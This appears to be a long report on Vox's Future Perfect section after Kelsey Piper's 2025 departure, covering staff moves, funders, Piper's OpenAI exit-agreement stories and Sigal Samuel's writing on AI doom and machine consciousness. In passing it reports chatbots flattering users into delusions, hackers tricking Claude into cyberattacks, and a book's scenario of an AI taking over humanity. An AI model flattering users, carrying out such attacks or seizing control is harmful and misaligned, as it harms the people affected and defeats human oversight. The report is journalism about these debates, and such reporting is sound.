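# Vox Future Perfect's coverage of AI after Kelsey Piper left in 2025

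## Future Perfect, Kelsey Piper's departure and the people who remained

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, an American news and opinion site that specialises in explaining the news. Vox launched it in October 2018 to report on the world's largest problems through the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Its subjects include global poverty, animal farming, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Kelsey Piper was one of its first three writers and became its best-known reporter on AI risk. In August 2025 a new magazine, The Argument, announced her as a staff writer. Two other senior people, Dylan Matthews and Bryan Walsh, left Vox for the same philanthropic funder over roughly the next year, while Sigal Samuel stayed.

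### Why Vox started the section

The section grew out of an old argument between Matthews and Ezra Klein, who worked together at the Washington Post before Klein co-founded Vox. Piper told the story in *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk at a conference of effective altruists. When Matthews was covering some procedural detail in the Senate, he would ask whether it was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria". Matthews gave a more sober version in a newsletter for the section's first anniversary. He and Klein had wanted to know what they would write about if their only instruction was to pick the most important subjects in the world, especially those that other outlets neglected.

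The Rockefeller Foundation funded Future Perfect from its launch, giving $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), a launch-day report from Harvard's journalism foundation. Matthews led the section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, and wrote for it alongside Piper and Abby Higgins. The section also had a weekly podcast and a twice-weekly newsletter.

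Piper told her audience that she, Matthews and Klein were effective altruists and were doing the work because they thought it could do a lot of good. She also insisted that Future Perfect was "not an EA project". Vox had avoided a name like "Effective Altruism Vox", partly to keep its editorial independence. She said that if GiveWell, the charity evaluator to which the section referred readers, turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts", the section would cover it in detail. Later in the talk, she said Future Perfect would take the audience's money because three writers could not cover every story in its remit.

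Piper acted on the promise about independence in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous donor in effective altruism and had also given grant money to Vox. She interviewed him about the collapse by direct message and published the conversation.

### Piper's reporting on AI

AI was only one of Piper's subjects. In mid-2024 her Vox author page, *Kelsey Piper*, also listed climate change, vaccine development and factory farms, and credited her with writing the section's newsletter. In the 2019 talk she described two kinds of AI article: long ones that made the general case for worrying about advanced AI, and shorter ones that reported advances and discussed what they meant for someone with that worry. She said AI pieces drew readers "pretty well", while articles on global health rarely reached more than about 10,000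 loyal readers.

She also passed on a doubt she had heard from effective altruists, who worried that publicity might teach the public a simple story in which tech companies are about to do something stupid with AI and regulators should stop them. They thought this left out the technical problems that any developer, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, would face and that even strict rules might not solve. Coverage that promoted the simple story could use up public goodwill and hinder later efforts.

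Piper's most consequential AI reporting was about the conduct of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 May 2024, as senior safety researchers were leaving the company, Piper (2024) explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* why so few former employees criticised it. She had seen OpenAI's exit paperwork and wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog of the software developer Willison (2024), that the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which for many of them was probably worth millions of dollars.

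The threat worked because people at technology companies accept lower salaries in return for equity. Business Insider explained in its account of the affair that equity is often the larger part of an employee's compensation. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents his full reply alongside Piper's two stories.

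In the second of those stories, published on 22 May, Piper checked that apology against leaked company documents. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reproduces its opening, which describes staff who had to sign fairly quickly or put their equity at risk. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But the blogger Hasnain quotes Piper's account of a separation letter, signed by Kwon, which plainly stated that departing staff had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Piper also published incorporation documents that Altman had signed on 10 April 2023.

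Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know. Piper wrote more cautiously that the documents "complicate" the executives' claim of ignorance. Her wording seems right, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. The letter is harder to explain away in Kwon's case, because it is short and contains the demand.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. On 23 May it confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It also notified current employees of the change.

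OpenAI's fix was incomplete at first. When a group of current and former employees published an open letter about AI safety the following month, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their charges lacked detail because agreements with the company still kept them from saying more. By then OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language. Piper later wrote in a forum discussion that she was quite confident the company had widely retracted the contract. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, with a brief that accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The old agreement would have barred any of the twelve who had signed it from this sort of public criticism for life.

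Before Piper left, Future Perfect had a reporter who could obtain internal documents from a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) and whose stories changed how that lab treated its staff. It would be unfair to hold every later article to that standard, since most of Piper's work was explanation and argument.

### The move to The Argument

On 17 August 2025, a day before The Argument launched, Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, reported in *The left gets a new publication* (2025) that the magazine had hired Piper and the editor Jordan Weissmann as staff writers. Piper is not a co-founder of the magazine, which was started by Jerusalem Demsas, previously of The Atlantic, who runs it as editor-in-chief and chief executive.

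The announcement came in August 2025, but Piper may have stopped working for Vox earlier. Tani called her "a former contributing editor" of Future Perfect, while The Argument's *The Team* describes her as a former staff writer there. Her Vox author page listed her as "Senior Writer" in mid-2024. These titles need not conflict, because publications often give the title of contributing editor to writers who aren't full-time staff. Piper may have moved to a looser arrangement between mid-2024 and the summer of 2025. A before-and-after comparison of the section's coverage should therefore treat August 2025 as the latest plausible date of her departure and allow for uncertainty about her role in the preceding months.

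Piper still covered AI at the new magazine, along with technology, science and politics. The magazine competed with Future Perfect for the same readers.

Her move also drew a hostile review of her years at Vox. In *A Losing “Argument”*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, Silverman (2025) wrote that she had produced "a series of tech-boosting columns" under the "title-says-it-all rubric" of Future Perfect, but he cited none of them. Future Perfect was the name of a whole section, not just her columns, and it also published pieces on malaria and pig farming.

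Silverman's charge fits Piper's AI coverage badly. Her best-known AI stories showed a leading AI company threatening its own workers, and forced it to back down. The articles she described in a 2019 talk made the case that AI might be dangerous. The charge has more support in her remarks on plant-based meat. In the same talk she spoke warmly of it, noted that publicity helped companies such as Beyond Meat and Impossible Foods to spread, and hoped that the section's coverage had done some good that way. A critic could fairly call that boosting a technology, though she would presumably answer that she was boosting an alternative to factory farms. Silverman's article is mostly about The Argument's wealthy backers, and the line about Piper reads as an aside and does not amount to a finding about her work.

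### Who stayed and who left

By August 2022 the section had grown from three writers to a staff of nine. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists them as Walsh, Matthews, Piper, Samuel, Izzie Ramirez, Kenny Torrella, Muizz Akhtar, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg and Siobhan McDonough. Samuel, who writes about AI risk and AI consciousness, had therefore worked with Piper for years and was not hired to replace her.

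Matthews, who had conceived the section, was the first to leave after Piper. Roush (2025) reported on 28 October 2025, in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, that he was joining Open Philanthropy after 12 years at Vox. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Open Philanthropy to give away their fortune, and it is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving late in 2025. Matthews started there in December, in a fund for "abundance and growth" rather than in its AI programme.

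Walsh left ten months later. He was running the section in the spring of 2024, when he introduced himself to readers in a fundraising email as "the editor of Future Perfect" (Walsh, 2024). By 2026 he was senior editorial director of Vox and covered AI, population, climate and scientific progress. In *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*, Roush (2026) reported on 24 August 2026 that he had left to become a senior editor and writer there. Roush named no successor, but someone else may already have been handling the section from day to day, since Walsh's title had broadened.

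Shayna Korol, a newer writer with a background in biosecurity, also covered AI for the section in this period. She was previously a policy fellow at NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. An Open Philanthropy fellowship programme sponsored the post, which was for six to twelve months. That money paid for policy work at NTI and has no bearing on who funded her journalism at Vox.

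Open Philanthropy is connected to all these careers. It employed Matthews and Walsh, it sponsored Korol's earlier fellowship, and Tani lists it among the investors in The Argument, which raised about $4 million before its launch. These ties raise a serious concern, because a journalist who hopes to work for a funder has an incentive to be gentle with its favourite causes. But the jobs came after the journalism, and neither Roush nor Tani describes a donor or future employer altering a story. The moves show that the section and the funder draw on the same fairly small circle of people. In 2019 Piper told a hall of effective altruists that the section's founders were effective altruists too. If the coverage leaned toward the movement's concerns, the choice of writers is enough to explain it, without anyone giving instructions.

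### Donors, a licensing deal and a new owner

Open Philanthropy does not appear among the section's own major donors in the EA Forum's list. That list runs as follows:

| Donor | Years |
|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 |
| James McClave | 2020 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 |
| BEMC Foundation | 2021–2023 |

The list stops in 2023, two years before Piper's move, so it does not show who has paid for the section's AI coverage since. One donor on it may also have invested in Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. The EA Forum's article on Anthropic lists a James McClave among the investors in the first funding round, which raised $124 million, and a Jim McClave in the second. Moskovitz also invested in the first round, and Bankman-Fried led the second. The forum's two articles do not connect the investor with the donor, but if they are the same person, a past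 supporter of Future Perfect has owned part of a company that the section covers.

Individual Vox journalists also receive grants for AI reporting. In the same month as Piper's announcement, Vox (2025) named its senior correspondent Joshua Keating a fellow of the Outrider Foundation, with a grant to report on AI and nuclear weapons.

Such arrangements have become a point of dispute between AI companies and their critics. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported that OpenAI complained to NBC News about a reporter whose salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund. NBC then added a disclosure to the story. Tarbell's fellows have worked at several newsrooms, including The Verge, a sister site of Vox at the time. People familiar with the arrangements told Tani that the fellows answer to their own editors, but he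 still thought editors might want to think twice. He did not name Future Perfect among the hosts.

On 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second story, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a deal to license its journalism to OpenAI. Vox Media would also use OpenAI's technology to build products for readers and its own staff, according to OpenAI. The New York Magazine Union, which represents journalists at another Vox Media title, protested that its members had not heard that such a deal was being considered. Companies seldom settle such deals in a week, so the talks almost certainly overlapped with Piper's reporting, yet Vox published both stories. This was a very direct test of the section's independence from a business partner, but it happened before Piper left and is only weak evidence about later years.

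Vox (2026) promises, in its ethics policy as posted in July 2026, to disclose any current grant or investment relationship with a company it writes about, and states that funders have no influence on content. It says it will disclose other conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate". Read strictly, the firm promise covers only Vox's own current grant and investment relationships. A donor's private shareholding falls under the looser clause, and perhaps a licensing deal does too, so an editor decides in each article whether to disclose them.

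In May 2026, James Murdoch, the son of Rupert Murdoch, bought about half of Vox Media's assets, including the Vox site, for around $300 million and placed them under his company Lupa Systems. Piper and Matthews had already left. Walsh left three months after the sale, and Roush's notice gives no reason for Walsh's departure.

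## How Sigal Samuel wrote about AI risk and AI consciousness

In September 2025, about a month after The Argument announced Piper's move, Sigal Samuel published a long essay in Vox about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI more capable than all of humanity together, would kill every human being. Samuel sided with neither them nor their main opponents. She thought both camps were offering worldviews, which readers should examine closely before believing. Her other main AI subject was whether AI systems could be conscious, which she was already writing about while Piper was at Vox.

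### The rabbit and the duck

Samuel (2025), in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, says that reading two stories about the future of AI felt like looking at the well-known drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. In one story, everyone dies. In the other, AI is a normal technology that will matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and society will adapt to it if people research how to make it safe and regulate it properly.

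Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually weigh an argument against its counterargument and say which is stronger. In this debate, she found it hard to take both sides seriously at once. She saw this as a clue that she was looking at "two fundamentally different worldviews" rather than two sets of arguments. She defines a worldview as a combination of basic assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. Because these parts interlock, a false assumption or an unwelcome value can go unnoticed and make the whole story seem more plausible than it is.

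Samuel presents the pessimists' view first. Yudkowsky put the odds of human extinction from superintelligence at 99.5 percent, and Soares told her "above 95 percent". Soares objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff would shout for someone to stop the car, not discuss "gravity risk". The two men want all work on superintelligence to stop and would bomb data centres if nothing else worked.

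Their confidence rests partly on the claim that companies grow AI rather than build it. A television's makers understand its parts and how they fit together. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, but nobody knows exactly how the numbers inside it let it solve problems. Developers who don't understand a system will struggle to rule out bad behaviour. Samuel's example is chatbots that have flattered users into delusions. Nobody trained them to do this, ChatGPT will say that it shouldn't, and the flattery continued after companies tried to reduce it.

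This is good evidence that developers lack precise control over their products, but much weaker evidence for extinction, which also requires a superintelligence to arrive, have goals that leave no room for people, and defeat them.

The opposing story comes from the essay "AI as Normal Technology" by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that high benchmark scores do not always mean real usefulness, that capable systems can still be unreliable, and that institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where safety is at stake, so society would have time to respond. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts several of these points but thinks the pair use them to understate AI's impact. She also quotes their description of the essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". Samuel's term "worldview" therefore fits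 the normal-technology side by its own account, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's title states a proposition.

### Whether the label answers the premises

Calling a position a worldview describes how people hold it but doesn't settle whether its premises are true. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, identified three premises in his review of the book: superintelligence will inevitably come, it will inevitably try to eliminate all humans, and people can do nothing about this except decline to build it. He thought the second and third were much shakier than the book suggests.

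In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the book by restating its premises. The second is that a sufficiently powerful AI, built with anything like current methods, will pursue some goal so effectively that it rearranges the world to suit it, and humans probably won't survive. So when Marcus objects that today's systems have shown no malice, Mowshowitz can answer that indifference would be enough. Marcus also complained that the book's takeover scenario is very unlikely because it depends on a series of unlikely events. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story has backup plans and needs only one of them to succeed. His logic is sound, but the reply cannot show how many workable routes to takeover there would be, and the odds depend on that.

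These writers were answering the book or each other, not Samuel. Still, their exchange is an ordinary argument about premises, and others combined parts of the two stories. Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who doubted that superintelligence was close and so did not count himself a doomer, but agreed that releasing one at the current level of understanding would be "a profoundly dangerous act".

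Two leading advocates of opposing views agreed to a degree in a debate that dkalish described in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Kapoor faced Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects much faster progress, and both thought that artificial general intelligence would not come overnight. Kapoor expected that rebuilding whole industries around AI would take decades, as it did with electricity, and Lifland conceded that this was plausible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thesis by thesis. It disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control a superintelligence without first giving it the right goals. Someone could accept that advanced AI will spread slowly and still reject the claim about controlling a superintelligence.

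Samuel's experience of flipping between the two stories is therefore weak evidence about the structure of the debate. But she does not offer the label as a refutation, and she tells readers to pick the stories apart, as the people above were doing.

The label would have more force if nothing could count against the pessimists' view before the disaster itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make roughly that complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Given the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they had expected it to be full of evidence, but they found parables and analogies. They have an obvious stake in the matter, since they write on the site of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which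 is closer to Samuel's worry about hidden parts. Both objections could succeed, but only by addressing the book's actual reasoning.

Samuel's warning about smuggled values is harder to apply. Yudkowsky told her that superintelligence is humanity's only real chance of "colonizing the galaxies", and he still thinks it desirable if someone can learn to make it safe. Many readers will not share that ambition. A reviewer for Arc strongly disagreed with the authors' transhumanism, the hope that humans will re-engineer themselves into something greater, and noticed that they play it down in the book. The reviewer still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss them. That seems correct, since the extinction they warn about would include people who don't share their ambitions.

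Piper also reviewed the book, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She wrote that reviewers are tempted to reflect on the author or the cultural moment, but that with a claim like this one, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. This reads almost like an objection to Samuel's approach, though Piper does not present it as one. Samuel's method is useful to a newcomer who finds each side persuasive in turn and wants to know why. But anyone deciding whether to stop building superintelligence has to answer Piper's question first.

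### Views that fit neither story

Samuel asks whether people "might need a different narrative altogether". Vox told its newsletter subscribers that she thinks the best way of looking at AI "may be something else entirely".

The philosopher Kasirzadeh had already proposed one alternative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds until it can no longer recover. The accumulative view shares something with each of Samuel's stories. The stakes are as high as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but no single AI has to turn on humanity. The slow pace that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor doesn't guarantee safety, because the damage also builds up slowly.

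Others disagree with both camps mainly about the odds. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a modest defense of the book, arguing that it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure that everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue for a 10 percent chance and that he had not argued against one. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, adds that many safety researchers share the fear of an AI takeover but picture it differently. She thinks the differences matter because they lead to different research and policies.

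The intermediate view also has supporters inside the companies. A year after Samuel's essay, Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His estimate is far below Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, but too high to fit the view that AI is a normal technology. Samuel mentions that many researchers worry about existential risk, but the picture of the rabbit and the duck leaves them out.

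### One essay, two headlines

The essay circulated under two headlines. Vox's newsletter used "'AI will kill everyone' is not an argument. It's a worldview." The other was "The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview."

The newsletter's version is about a claim, while the other is about people, whom it calls by a mocking name. The word "selling" hints that they are pushing something on the public. Raymond Arnold answered a similar charge in *The title is reasonable*, which defends the book against critics who accused its authors of exaggerating. He pointed to years of writing in which Yudkowsky and Soares plainly mean what the book's title says.

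Both headlines also misdescribe the essay. Samuel writes that many of the book's arguments are "alarmingly compelling", so she can hardly think it has no arguments. She also applies the word "worldview" to the normal-technology camp, which a reader who saw only the headline would not know. Editors usually write headlines, so the sharper tone may not be hers.

### Whether an AI could suffer

Samuel's work on AI minds began earlier. In July 2025, Vox's *Technology* page listed her article on AI suffering, along with her pieces on what people can learn about AI "scheming" from chimpanzee research, the danger ChatGPT's endless reassurance poses to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's plan for safer AI. The page also listed new articles by Piper, including one about the chatbot Grok, so she was still publishing in Future Perfect that summer.

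Samuel's *AI systems could become conscious. What if they hate their lives?* begins with an email from a woman named Ericka, who believed she had found suppressed "souls" in ChatGPT. Samuel does not think that current language models have a subjective point of view, and most of the AI experts she has spoken to find it extremely unlikely. But she thought Ericka had raised a good question about whether people would have a duty to keep an AI from suffering if it did become conscious. Researchers call this subject model welfare.

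Samuel first explains why many specialists think a conscious machine is possible. In a survey of 166 consciousness researchers, more than two-thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes" when asked whether machines could have consciousness, now or in the future. Only 3 percent said no. The question covered any machine at any date, so the result is little evidence about whether ChatGPT is conscious. Many of these researchers are computational functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on the functions a system performs, not on whether it is made of flesh or silicon. She calls the opposite view "biological chauvinism", its opponents' name for it, but also gives the reasons in its favour: every known mind is biological, and consciousness may have evolved to keep vulnerable bodies alive.

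Robert Long, who directs the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, suggested thinking of pain in a machine as a signal that things are going much worse than expected. This resembles what neuroscientists call reward prediction error, which is the reward an agent receives minus the reward it predicted. Pain would correspond to a large negative value. Kyle Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, thought pleasure might consist of the reward signals in training. He also warned that human intuitions about an AI's wellbeing may be "almost useless".

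Samuel then compares two ways of testing for consciousness, the first of which looks at behaviour. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed asking an AI questions that should be easy only for a being with experiences, such as whether it could survive the deletion of its program. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing about consciousness and can imitate it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch compared this to watching *The Lord of the Rings*, which teaches a viewer a lot about Frodo but very little about the actor who plays him. Schneider would test systems before they are trained on text from the internet, which rules out the models that people most want to test.

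The same problem affects the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which expressed distress at malicious users and drifted into talk of cosmic unity when left to choose its own topics. Long attributed this talk to a feedback loop in which two copies of the model, trained to be agreeable and philosophical, kept affirming each other's most mystical remarks.

The second method looks at how a system is built. In 2023, Birch, Long and others listed the features that each of the main scientific theories of consciousness requires and checked AI systems for them. They concluded that no system of that time was conscious, but that engineers faced "no obvious technical barriers" to building one with the listed features. The method's weakness is that nobody knows which theory, if any, is right.

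Samuel suggests that consciousness may be a cluster concept, like Wittgenstein's example of "game", where several features count towards it but none is strictly necessary. She then sides with Schneider and Long, who suspect that a subjective point of view is essential after all. These ideas conflict, because a cluster concept in her sense has no essential feature. She also slips when she cites Fish's estimate of a 15 percent chance that current AIs are conscious and adds that the probability "will only increase" as AI advances, since she had correctly said earlier in the article that a system can be highly intelligent without being conscious.

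Long and Birch both advised Samuel that people should not build conscious AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had called in 2021 for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating it. Birch doubted that this would happen, since companies might produce consciousness by accident just by making their models larger, and he proposed licences with a code of practice. Schneider worried more about people seeing consciousness where there is none. She imagined someone letting a trolley kill a baby to spare a superintelligent AI.

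Samuel also considers whether sympathy for machines would leave less for people. Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino found in a 2019 study that people who supported animal rights were also more likely to support the rights of human minorities. Samuel adds that the pattern may not hold for AI.

Samuel returned to the subject that autumn with "Think your AI chatbot has become conscious? Here's what to do", whose subtitle had "good news" for anyone who believed a soul was trapped inside ChatGPT. In 2026 she wrote a column comparing an ant with ChatGPT.

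Samuel examines AI suffering more closely than she does extinction in one respect: she goes through the reasons for and against machine consciousness one at a time and presents her sources' disagreements about each. She also reports the suspicion that the whole subject serves the companies' interests. Schneider called Anthropic's welfare research "an ethics-washing effort" and feared that a company could one day blame a disaster on its AI's free choice.

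Next to her account of that research, Samuel discloses that James McClave, whose BEMC Foundation "helps fund Future Perfect", is an early investor in Anthropic. The foundation was still supporting the section in 2025.

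## How much the section covered AI companies and AI policy

Between late September 2025 and late January 2026, Future Perfect ran at least ten stories about AI. Three focused on a frontier lab or one of its products, and only one was mainly about a law. That autumn, Vox published more than twice as many AI stories under other labels, including its articles on chip exports, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. The available record is sparser after January 2026, so it supports only limited conclusions about the rest of that year.

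### Ten stories in four months

Most of the ten stories appear on Vox's *Technology* page, which lists stories from across the site with a section label beside each. Copies of the page survive from 1 January 2026 and from 11 December 2025, the latter with some older stories. Vox listed the stories newest first, so the stories on either side of an undated one show roughly when it ran. QOSHE's *Bryan Walsh*, an index of Walsh's articles, gives exact dates for his. The two longest pieces were an interview by Samuel, *Claude has an 80-page “soul document”* (2026), and one by Korol, *Will AI make research on humans… less human?* (2025).

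| Date | Author | Future Perfect story | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 October 2025 | Not known | California's AI transparency law | Law |
| 3 October 2025 | Walsh | OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2 | Company product |
| October 2025 | Samuel | What to do if a chatbot seems conscious | Consciousness |
| About 1 November 2025 | Korol | The "bigger story" in OpenAI's for-profit news | Company, biosecurity |
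| 14 November 2025 | Walsh | AI copies of dead celebrities' voices | Culture |
| Late November 2025 | Samuel | Resisting AI at work | Jobs |
| 12 December 2025 | Korol | AI in research on human subjects | Science, regulation |
| Mid-December 2025 | Samuel | A 2,000-year-old debate and AI | Ethics |
| Mid-January 2026 | Pratik Pawar | ChatGPT Health and diagnosis | Medicine |
| 28 January 2026 | Samuel | The document that shapes Claude's character | Company, ethics |

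Ten is a minimum, since the count leaves out Samuel's September essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and her later column about an ant and ChatGPT because their labels are uncertain. It also leaves out Walsh's 13 December article on how AI might revive the search for new ideas, which ran in a special series called The Case for Growth.

From late March to the end of July 2025, before Piper's move, 1 of Walsh's 22 Vox articles had AI in the headline, or 2 if an article on self-driving cars counts. From 2 August to Christmas, after the move, 3 of 28 did. His share did not fall, though with numbers this small one extra article would change the comparison.

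Walsh mostly wrote about human progress, such as falling murder rates, vaccines and safer cities. In November he explained why the section's annual list of influential people would return to global health. "The most urgent story in our wheelhouse is the squeeze on foreign aid," he wrote. That was a reasonable priority in a year when the United States had gutted its aid agency.

### Stories about the companies

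Samuel's January interview with Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the section's closest look at a frontier lab. Askell wrote most of the document that describes the character Claude should have, which staff call the "soul doc". She first trained Claude on specific principles and rules but came to think it needed something broader, and the revised document says Claude should know how "to be a good person". Samuel explains this as virtue ethics, the school of moral philosophy that puts good character and judgment ahead of fixed rules.

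Samuel first asked whether the document shapes Claude's actual values or only the values it pretends to have. Askell replied that she wanted "more and better science around this". For now, she judges a trained model as a whole by whether its answers show more nuance and understanding. Samuel also reports that, in the document, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist if the company shuts it down, and apologises in case it is causing Claude something like suffering.

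The interview is original reporting, but it differs from Piper's OpenAI stories, which relied on papers the company had not meant to release. In the interview, an employee explained a document her employer endorsed. Near the top, Samuel repeated her disclosure about the BEMC Foundation, which was still helping to fund the section.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made fun of the article on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. When they said "soul", their audience called out "Ridicule as praxis!" Parts of Samuel's article were easy to mock. She calls Askell the nearest thing Claude has to a mother, and writes that Claude "begged" her to ask whether Askell was proud of it. But her opening question, whether Claude is pretending, is one a sceptic would ask.

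OpenAI appeared more often, usually through its products. The headline of Walsh's commentary on Sora 2 called the video generator "an unholy abomination". Pawar's article, which was on Vox's home page in mid-January, was friendlier to the technology. Its headline said AI was "uncannily good at diagnosis" but that its makers would not say so, and the line below promised to explain what ChatGPT Health could not tell people.

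Korol's story was the only one in the table prompted by a question of who controls a lab. It began with OpenAI's change of corporate structure, the subject of the long dispute over its nonprofit roots, but the "bigger story" in her headline was about biological weapons. AI can help people create them, and Korol, who has a background in biosecurity, asked whether it could also help create safeguards.

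### Laws and politics

On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first American state law to impose specific transparency duties on AI companies. It requires large developers to publish how they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities and to report severe incidents to the authorities, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. It also strengthens legal protection for employees who raise safety concerns.

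Future Perfect covered the law within days, judging by the story's place just below Walsh's Sora article. In the headline, it asked whether the law would "actually prevent major disasters". The doubt is reasonable for any disclosure law, since a company can publish a poor safety plan as easily as a good one, but disclosure also gives regulators and reporters something to check.

Piper had covered the debate over California's previous AI safety bill. Her Vox author page in July 2024 listed an interview with Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that bill.

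Korol's December article was about a different kind of regulation, the rules that protect people who take part in research. American institutions that do federally funded research on people must get approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board. Korol traced these protections to public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which medical workers withheld syphilis treatment from Black men for 40 years, and to the ethical principles in the 1979 Belmont Report. She then interviewed Tamiko Eto, whose consultancy helps review boards assess research that involves AI.

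The article concludes that the rules have not kept up with the use of AI in research. AI could make research more efficient and improve health care, but only with proper oversight. Researchers may use people's data in ways those people don't know about or consent to, and underrepresented groups bear the greatest risk. This is a substantial policy subject, but very different from how governments should control frontier labs.

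Samuel tended to approach politics through advice to the reader. In a November article, she advised workers who felt that employers were forcing AI on them to start by building a movement. In the Vox newsletter *Imagine a world without Trump*, Courage recommended another of Samuel's columns, about raising children for a future that AI might dominate. Samuel suggested bringing up humane people and also acting now to shape a more human-driven future.

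Before Piper left, Matthews had written about AI as a matter of party politics. In "The right refuses to take AI seriously," he accused Republicans of gutting the safety net while automation threatened to destroy jobs on a large scale. He also wrote about why people were still much better than AI at forecasting. Both articles were among the 10 latest on his Vox author page, *Dylan Matthews*, as it stood in June 2025, and the first carried the Future Perfect label. No later AI article by him has been found from the few months before he left Vox, apart from the staff's review of its predictions for 2025, to which he contributed.

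Vox had also released *Good Robot*, a podcast series about AI, in March 2025. None of the section's later AI stories were on that scale. But such series are occasional projects, and Future Perfect might not have made another within the year even if Piper had stayed.

### AI stories under other labels

Across the two copies of the Technology page, 29 headlines mention AI, an AI company or product, or data centres, not counting a standing guide to the subject. Eight carry the Future Perfect label. The other 21 are labelled Technology (seven), Podcasts (five), Politics (four), The Case for Growth (two), and Climate, Culture and The Highlight (one each).

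Joshua Keating, who covers foreign policy, wrote three of the four Politics stories. In November he described how Chinese hackers tricked Claude into attacking governments and companies. In December he explained the debate over Donald Trump's decision on selling AI chips to China, in which opponents of the sales "were no match for the world's most valuable company". In the third story, he argued that people worry about the wrong danger when they think about AI and nuclear weapons. Keating's *How to kill a rogue AI* was published on 2 January 2026 as part of his Outrider Foundation fellowship.

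Vox also covered AI catastrophe outside Future Perfect. Eric Levitz wrote "The most likely AI apocalypse" for The Highlight, about how AI could lead most people into an inescapable trap. In 2026 Marina Bolotnikova wrote for Vox about the popular revolt against data centres. She thought fear of AI itself, which she shared, was a deeper cause of the revolt than people's complaints about noise, water and electricity.

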